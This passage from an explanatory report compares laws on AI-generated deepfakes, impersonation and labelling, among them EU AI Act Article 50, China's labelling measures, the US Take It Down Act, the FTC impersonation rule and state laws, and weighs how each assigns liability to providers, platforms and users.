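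Foreseeability alone can't decide who should pay, because everybody can foresee that swindlers will use chatbots to write letters. The EU's rule for sexual images works better because it adds a second condition, that the provider failed to take reasonable and adequate precautions. Regulators don't have to prove what xAI wanted, and the rule can still allow tools whose misuse nobody knows how to prevent. Precautions against nude pictures of real people also place little burden on honest users.

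Fines go to public authorities, so victims have to claim compensation separately. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes producers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. A court deciding whether a product was defective has to consider its foreseeable use. But the directive covers only certain losses, such as physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damaged property. A woman humiliated by a picture but without a medical diagnosis would need another claim, perhaps under privacy law.

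### Laws against misrepresentation

Securities and consumer law already cover exaggerated claims about AI products. Most newer laws require labels, ban impersonation or require the removal of pictures.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it covers | In force in December 2026? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and professional users | Notices, machine-readable marks and deepfake labels | Yes, since 2 August, with extra time for marks from older systems until 2 December | National authorities and the AI Office, since August |
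| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms, app stores and people who post | Visible labels and hidden marks, and a ban on removing or forging them | Yes, since September 2025 | The internet regulator has penalised accounts over unlabelled material |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms | Nonconsensual images, real or AI-generated | Yes: the crime since May 2025, the removal duty since May 2026 | Federal prosecutors for the crime, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for removal |
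| FTC impersonation rule | Anyone who poses as a business or government body in commerce | False identity or affiliation, with or without AI | Yes, since April 2024 | Five cases in its first year |
| California AI Transparency Act | Developers of generators with more than a million monthly users | Hidden marks, optional visible labels and a free checking tool | Yes, from 2 August 2026, after a delay | Penalties of $5,000 per violation per day |
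| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | People who use someone's voice or likeness without permission, and makers of tools mainly for that purpose | Unauthorised imitation | Yes, since July 2024 | Mainly lawsuits by the people imitated |

Article 50 of the AI Act divides transparency duties between the company that makes an AI system (the provider) and the organisation that publishes its output (the deployer). According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, and generated material must carry a machine-readable mark. Both duties fall on providers, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, while deployers must tell people when they are seeing a deepfake or an AI-generated text on a matter of public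 interest. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply. SCL's *European Commission publishes first draft of Code of Practice* (2025) reported that independent experts were drafting it, with a final version due in June 2026. Signing the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can impose common rules instead.

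Even full compliance would leave large gaps. The donor who gave an archive an invented recording of a village dance was acting privately, so Article 50 would not have required him to label it, although the company that made the generator would have had to mark the file. The column by the invented journalist Ervin B. Hoskins might not have needed a label either if it had appeared in Europe, because text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Article 50 also doesn't require a label saying that an author doesn't exist.

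China's measures also bind ordinary people who post generated material online. Users must declare that the material is AI-generated, and platforms must check for hidden marks and add a notice if they find a mark or suspect that AI made the material. A service can supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. The record makes careless users easier to trace, but it also somewhat reduces the privacy of people with innocent reasons for wanting an unlabelled file.

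Labeling a sexual picture as fabricated does little for the person it shows, so the Take It Down Act makes publishing it a crime and requires covered platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request from that person. The removal duty applies to the developer of the image generator only if the same company also runs a covered platform. It also depends on the victim finding the picture, and other people may have copied it by then.

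The FTC's rule fits the case of the cloned employer well, because posing as an officer of a business violates it, and the FTC can seek refunds for victims. The rule wouldn't cover a swindler who clones a grandson's voice, since he is impersonating neither a business nor a government. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. An earlier version of that proposal would also have held companies liable for supplying tools they had reason to know impostors would use. That provision raises the same question about design as Grok does.

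Tennessee's law covers a tool whose main purpose is unauthorised imitation, but probably not a general voice-cloning service that scammers also use. A maker could therefore leave out a consent check as long as most of its business was legitimate.

European law also places responsibility on platforms. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some used AI-generated likenesses of public figures to promote investments. The Commission suggested verifying advertisers and sharing warnings with banks, neither of which requires detecting AI. Meta can still reply, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

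Laws against political deepfakes are harder to defend in the United States, because the Constitution protects much false and satirical speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. One would have required platforms to block or label the deepfakes, which conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The other restricted distributing them, which the judge found violated the right to free speech.
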